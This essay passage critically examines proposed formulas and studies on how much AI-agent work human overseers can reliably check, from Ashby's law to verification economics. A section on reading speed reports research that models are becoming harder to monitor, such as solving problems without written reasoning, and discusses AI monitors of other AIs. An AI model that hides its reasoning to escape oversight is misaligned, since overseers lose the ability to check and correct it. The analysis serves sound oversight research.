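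The same experiment also provides evidence that people can improve. They caught 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how they had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks revealed the defect more often and they more often understood the results. People who used agents more often were also no worse at catching defects. If using agents did large and quick harm to this ability, they presumably would have been worse. But the study had only 36 people and no measurements from before they began using agents, so it can't rule out a slow decline.

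Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Participants improved in the second half of the experiment, which suggests that people can adapt quickly. But the researchers had told them which of their solutions had failed, and developers may not learn about a missed error for months, if at all.

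Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records of what an agent did would help but would not solve the problem, because people rarely read explanations closely and the explanations can be wrong. Similarly, some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* exposed a defect but did not recognise it, even though the information was in front of them. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety policies already require people to oversee the systems in use now.

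They recommend that employers schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and avoid choosing overseers who benefit from approving the work. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The reviewer could have stopped looking, but could also have learned the program, or the agent could have started writing clearer code. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff, and that people might change their behaviour to suit the measure. A reviewer could satisfy it by leaving each file open for longer.

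Planted errors would test more directly whether people get worse over time. Every few months, a company could have developers review code changes with known defects, without AI help, and compare those who use agents most with colleagues who use them less. The company would need results from before the heavy users started using agents, because people who choose to rely on agents may already have been better or worse reviewers.

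## Do the proposed formulas for AI oversight capacity hold?

Planting errors in agents' work is slow, and the result applies to one team. A formula would be quicker, and several authors have recently proposed one. Some start from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), some from Shannon's theory of channels, and some from economics. Each formula needs a figure for human capacity, so its reliability depends heavily on where that figure comes from.

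### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. It concerns regulators, such as thermostats or plant operators, that are meant to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. A regulator with only a few possible responses can't cancel out a large number of different disturbances.

Let D be the disturbance, R the response and Z the outcome. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Someone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance, so H(Z|R) is at least H(D|R). Knowing the response can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so

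H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

The response can't carry more information about the disturbance than its own entropy, so I(D;R) ≤ H(R), and therefore

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The last line is Ashby's law. If a plant has eight equally likely faults (3 bits) and its operator has two possible responses (at most 1 bit), at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome. To get the same outcome every time, the operator needs at least eight responses. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's conclusion that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety".

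A regulator can have enough responses and still regulate badly. The derivation shows that uncertainty about the outcome falls by at most I(D;R), the information that the responses carry about the disturbances. A reviewer who approves or rejects each action by coin toss has one bit of variety but doesn't reduce that uncertainty at all. I(D;R) equals the limit set by variety only if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, a case that *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out.

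The law also depends heavily on how one counts disturbances. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls this the key assumption in any real application. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) counts two situations separately only if they need different responses. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) notes that a controller does not need to match every microscopic difference in its environment.

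The number of disturbances an overseer faces depends on the job. Eight dangerous commands count as one disturbance if the developer only has to reject them, because rejection has the same outcome for all eight, while eight bugs that need different repairs count as eight. Ashby's law is therefore more restrictive for people who have to correct an agent's work than for people who only have to block it. The law doesn't account for the time or attention either group needs to tell a good action from a bad one.

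### The CASE inequalities

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply Ashby's law to companies that run AI agents. They argue that agents' possible behaviour multiplies as companies add agents and tools, while human variety stays fixed, so unaided oversight must fail mathematically. Their first condition for adequate oversight is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where A is the agents' behaviour that needs regulating and O is the oversight system. The right-hand side is the definition of the mutual information I(A;O). That also equals H(O) − H(O|A), and H(O|A) can't be negative, so the right-hand side can never exceed H(O). The condition holds for any two things with probabilities, including an agent's commands and tomorrow's weather.

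The table applies it to four overseers when one action in ten is bad. A is whether an action is bad, and O is the overseer's verdict. The third overseer is the reviewer from the first worked example, who also rejects 5% of good actions.

| Overseer | H(O), bits | I(A;O), bits | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Catches 80% of errors | 0.54 | 0.21 | yes |
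| Makes no mistakes | 0.47 | 0.47 | yes |

The overseer who tosses a coin passes by the widest margin. The margin is H(O|A), the uncertainty in the verdicts that the agents' actions don't explain, so a larger margin means noisier oversight.

Telukunta and colleagues may have meant H(A|O) to stand for the uncertainty a company will tolerate. Replacing it with a fixed tolerance T gives H(O) ≥ H(A) − T, which is Ashby's law. A better requirement would be I(A;O) ≥ H(A) − T, because the coin-tosser would fail it. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors would also fail, providing 0.21 bits when 0.37 are required. But calculating I(A;O) requires knowing which actions were bad, and a company that knows this can count the misses instead.

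The second condition is

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

V stands for variety and G for the "gain" from tools such as automated triage, summaries and rules that send only exceptions to a person. The condition must hold when the agents' variety peaks. Telukunta and colleagues call it a "falsifiable design condition" and want companies to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy.

Unlike the first condition, this one could be false, but its result depends on the unit used to measure variety. Ashby's law involves division when variety is a number of possibilities and subtraction when it is in bits, as *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) sets out. Telukunta and colleagues don't specify which unit they mean. Suppose 20 agents each choose among ten equally likely actions, and an overseer can approve an action, reject it or ask for a change.

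| What one counts | Agents | Overseer | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of actions by all 20 agents | 10²⁰ | 3 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| The same combinations, in bits | 66 | 1.6 | 42 |
| Correct responses to one action at a time | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last row requires no help from tools, because the overseer already has every response that an action could call for. It is also the closest to how people review agents' work. In that case, the time it takes to judge each action limits them, and the inequality doesn't include that time.

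The gain is just as hard to measure. A filter that forwards one request in a hundred to a person cuts what the person sees a hundredfold, whether or not it forwards the dangerous requests. To find out whether the gain is real, a company would have to measure how many errors get past the filter and the person together.

In their instrument for assessing companies, Telukunta and colleagues ask for "variety budget calculations" as evidence, but the instrument includes no worked calculation or figure for human capacity. They acknowledge that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in production and leave better methods to future work.

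Their empirical studies don't fill this gap. They classified 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that weak human oversight played some part in 69% of them. But their category covers overseers who lacked the authority to act or an adequate picture of the agent, as well as those who lacked capacity, so the figure doesn't show how many people were overloaded. Oversight was the primary failure in only two cases, one of which was a conventional security breach. (Their rules assign each failure to the earliest safeguard that could have stopped it, which tends to make oversight secondary.)

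The argument is more persuasive as a warning about growth. Ten agents that can all affect one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Telukunta and colleagues report that when their own platforms made agents easy to deploy, oversight became the constraint on further growth. They don't give figures, but the mechanism is plausible and is a good reason to fund more oversight in the same budget as more agents.

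### A capacity theorem for delegated work

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a more precise model. An agent does a share *s* of its tasks correctly. A reviewer checks a random share *b* of the tasks, and catches and fixes a share *c* of the errors in them. The error rates are then

e₀ = 1 − s for unreviewed tasks, and e₁ = (1 − s)(1 − c) for reviewed tasks.

Azevedo treats both kinds of task as noisy channels that transmit a zero or a one. A channel that gets a share *e* of symbols wrong has a capacity of 1 − h(e) bits, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The capacity of the whole arrangement is the weighted average

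C = (1 − b)·[1 − h(e₀)] + b·[1 − h(e₁)]

The table shows the result for an agent that is right 80% of the time and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors.

| Share of tasks reviewed | Errors left | Capacity (bits per task) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.28 |
| 25% | 16.5% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 6% | 0.67 |

The theorem is that C is this system's capacity in Shannon's sense. It follows from Shannon's result, provided that reviews are random and recorded and the tasks are independent.

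To benefit from the theorem, a company would need a suitable code, which in practice would mean spreading each decision over many tasks, for example by having several agents do the same work and comparing their answers. A company that sends each task through once gets the error rates in the second column, which it can calculate without information theory. With half the tasks reviewed, 87% come out right, compared with the theorem's limit of about 88% under Azevedo's conversion from bits to quality.

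The terms *b* and *c* represent the human limit. Azevedo's "review budget", *b*, is only the average share of tasks that somebody reviews. It doesn't represent hours, attention or bits, and every review uses the same amount of it, however long it takes.

The model also assumes that the catch rate stays the same however much the reviewer has to check, so in the model reviewing more is always better. If the reviewer instead caught 70% of the errors in the tasks they checked when checking half of them, but only 30% when rushing through all of them, checking half would leave 13% of tasks wrong and checking all would leave 14%. A measure of overload should predict this fall in the catch rate, but here it has to be supplied as an input.

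Azevedo also derives how much review is needed to reach a quality target *q*:

b ≥ (q − s) / [(1 − s)·c]

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, they must review at least 85% of its work to reach a target of 80% accuracy. Azevedo chose the 65% catch rate for illustration. In the experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers caught 57% and intermediate ones 39%. At those rates, advanced programmers would have to review at least 97% of the work and intermediate ones 142%, so the intermediate programmers could never reach the target. The formula can therefore convert a catch rate into a staffing requirement, but the result is reliable only if the catch rate is accurate.

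A further result in *Minimal Oversight* has a limit that is actually in bits. Azevedo estimates that quality falls by about 0.02 for each bit of entropy in a workflow, meaning the unpredictability of which route a task takes, which tools the agents use and when things happen. A system that could reach a quality of 0.80 and needs only 0.50 can then tolerate

(0.80 − 0.50) / 0.02 = 15 bits

or about 33,000 equally likely paths. This might look like the long-sought limit in bits, but it describes the agents' choices rather than anything a person processes, and the 0.02 comes from Azevedo's own simulations.

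The bit count also depends on how precisely times are recorded. Using milliseconds instead of seconds adds about 10 bits for each step whose timing varies smoothly. At 0.02 per bit, that would lower the predicted quality by about 0.20 per step, even though the work hadn't changed. Anyone using the formula would have to re-estimate the 0.02 coefficient for each way of recording the workflow.

Azevedo acknowledges most of these limits. The simulations keep the catch rate fixed and generate their data from the same assumptions as the formulas, so they check the mathematics rather than how people behave. A table of what a company can observe lists the catch rate as something to infer from reviewed errors. But the records may not include errors the reviewer missed, so a company would still need planted errors or a second check to estimate the rate.

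### Human feedback as a two-stage channel

People also influence AI systems by judging their answers during training. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models this with two channels in a row:

U → H → Y

U is what the person really wants, H is the judgment they form, and Y is the feedback they give, such as a rating. Information is lost in both channels, from U to H and from H to Y. Y can't carry more information about U than the channel with the lower capacity allows. Cao calls the average of this limit over different contexts the total capacity, and suspects that forming the judgment is usually the bottleneck.

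Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want, and the system has to work out which from the feedback. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate:

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

C is the capacity in bits. With 1,024 possibilities and a capacity of 3 bits, the system must be wrong at least 60% of the time. To be wrong only 10% of the time, it needs at least 8 bits. As what people want gets more complicated, the required capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Cao's general version allows for mistakes of different sizes.

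Cao concludes that collecting more feedback can't overcome this minimum, which is true in the model because each piece of feedback concerns a new target. But if someone answers many questions about one fixed goal, each answer can narrow down what the goal is. Twenty yes-or-no answers, each carrying at most one bit, can together identify one possibility in a million. The conclusion therefore applies to a system that gets a single rating for each new wish, and much less to one that learns a person's stable preferences over many conversations.

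Cao also uses this capacity to derive an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the system's error on its training data plus a penalty that depends on how far training moved the system from its starting point. Cao shows that the capacity limits this distance on average. After substituting that limit, the penalty is at least √(C/2), where C is the capacity in natural units of 1.44 bits. The penalty reaches 100 percentage points at a capacity of 2.9 bits, so in the example with 1,024 possibilities and a capacity of 3 bits, we would learn only that the error rate is between 60% and 100%. A company could get a tighter upper limit by measuring how far training moved the system, but it would then not need to know the human capacity.

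None of these bounds contains a number from human data, and Cao lists measuring the capacity as a priority for future work. The capacity would also differ for each kind of question, since Cao defines it for a given mix of wishes and contexts rather than for a person. The bounds also concern how well feedback conveys what someone wants, not how well an overseer notices mistakes such as an agent deleting the wrong directory.

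### Reading speed

A simpler argument is that agents write faster than people read. The 3,200 words from one agent task take about 13 minutes to read, so three agents that each finish such a task every ten minutes produce four times as much text as one person can read in that time. The amount of text and the reading speed both come from observation, unlike the inputs to the other formulas.

The argument rules out reading everything, but few overseers try to. Someone who checks a random sample of 400 tasks can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points, whether the agents did 40,000 tasks or 40 million. Sampling works badly for rare disasters, though. If a single action wipes the database, an overseer who looks at a random 1% of actions has a 1% chance of seeing it.

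Summaries also reduce the reading. A 100-word summary of those 3,200 words takes 25 seconds to read, and the developer can open the full record if something looks odd. But this works only if the summary mentions whatever would have looked odd in the full record. The number of words an agent writes is therefore a poor measure of its overseer's work, and the shorter version is sometimes harder to check.

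Even the full record may omit important information. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other programs can check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends such monitoring but cautions that it misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One is their need to write out their working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, without any written working. For earlier models, the limit was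 about 6 minutes.

If an agent stops writing out its reasoning and its record shrinks from 3,200 words to 800, the overseer's reading time falls from 13 minutes to about 3. A measure based on reading speed would count this as an improvement, even though the overseer has less evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

Faster reading would not solve the problem either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common practice of having one AI model monitor another by reviewing its actions, its reasoning or both. Such a monitor can read far faster than a person, but the institute is concerned about what these monitors can catch.

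### The price of checking

Economists have asked when a check is worth paying for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI makes work cheap, people's capacity to verify that work becomes the main limit on the economy. This would explain why AI caught on early for chat and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

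cost to verify = w·t / S

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's experience. The time can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, or years for an investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee problems without waiting for them. But experts also charge more, so someone with three times the experience and four times the wage is 33% more expensive per check.

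The human limit enters the formula through S, which seems hard to measure. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to spot a bug that would otherwise surface after three months, or about 500 working hours. For the formula to match the reviewer's actual time, S has to be about 3,000. If the bug would surface after one eight-hour working day instead, S has to be 48. The same person would therefore need a different amount of "experience" for each bug. Catalini and colleagues treat the waiting time partly as a period of liability for an undetected error. This makes the formula more sensible as a price, but no easier to use for predicting how long a review takes.

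Another obstacle is how the formulas define human verification. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that code either passes or fails, it counts as ordinary execution that a machine can do, so human verification by definition includes only the checks that nobody has managed to measure.

They sum up the danger as a "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can be misleading because the two shares may cover different tasks. Consider 100 tasks:

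| | People can afford to verify | People can't afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents can do cheaply** | 40 | 20 |
| **Agents can't do cheaply** | 20 | 20 |

Agents can do 60 tasks and people can verify 60, so the gap is zero. But people can verify only 40 of the tasks that agents can do, so a third of the work agents can do would go unverified. Catalini and colleagues also define the verifiable share, which here is those 40 tasks. Comparing it with the 60 tasks agents can do is a better guide to the risk than the gap is.

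These definitions contain no measurements of how much checking a person can do. Their main contribution is about incentives. If an agent costs 1 euro per task and a proper check costs 50 euros, a company may prefer to skip the check and accept the occasional loss, especially if customers or the public bear most of that loss. So a company can have too little oversight even if its reviewers have spare capacity. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

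### Deciding what to review

The strongest argument for these formulas is that they can help a company allocate its reviewers' time even if they can't measure capacity. For this, the company only needs to know which checks are more valuable than others, and it may know that before it knows how much its reviewers can handle.

Azevedo gives the most detailed advice. In Azevedo's simulations, sending uncertain items to the right reviewer raised average quality from 0.545 to 0.579. The benefit disappears if the agent is about equally good at everything. Azevedo also recommends correcting errors early in a chain of agents, since a mistake in the first step can spoil several later ones. This advice is plausible, but the simulations didn't compare the method with strong alternatives, such as the rules of thumb software testers already use.

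Another useful recommendation is to record an agent's success rate before and after review. If an agent is right 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the 90% might conclude that the agent no longer needs a reviewer.

Bits can help in choosing questions when the aim is to learn what someone wants, because questions whose answers are hard to predict yield more bits. But ranking error checks by bits can give the wrong order, because bits don't measure how much harm an error does. The table compares three invented kinds of code change.

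| | Wording on a web page | Billing code | Live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance the reviewer catches it | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Harm if it gets through (points) | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Minutes to check | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Uncertainty about errors, in bits per minute of checking | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Harm prevented per minute | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A reviewer who ranks the work by bits per minute should start with the web page, but ranking it by harm prevented puts the database first, then the billing code, and the web page last.

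The order is fairly robust to bad estimates. If the reviewer catches only half as many errors of every kind, all three figures in the last row halve and the order stays the same. The database stays first unless the reviewer's chance of catching database errors is below 12.5% instead of 50%. The order of the other two is more sensitive, since the billing code drops to last place if the reviewer catches 30% of its errors instead of 40%.

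A company could make such a table from its incident records, a few timed reviews and some planted errors. A reviewer could use it to decide how to spend the next hour. To work out how many reviewers it needs, the company would also need to know how many changes of each kind will arrive, how much harm it can accept, and how the catch rates fall when reviewers have to hurry.
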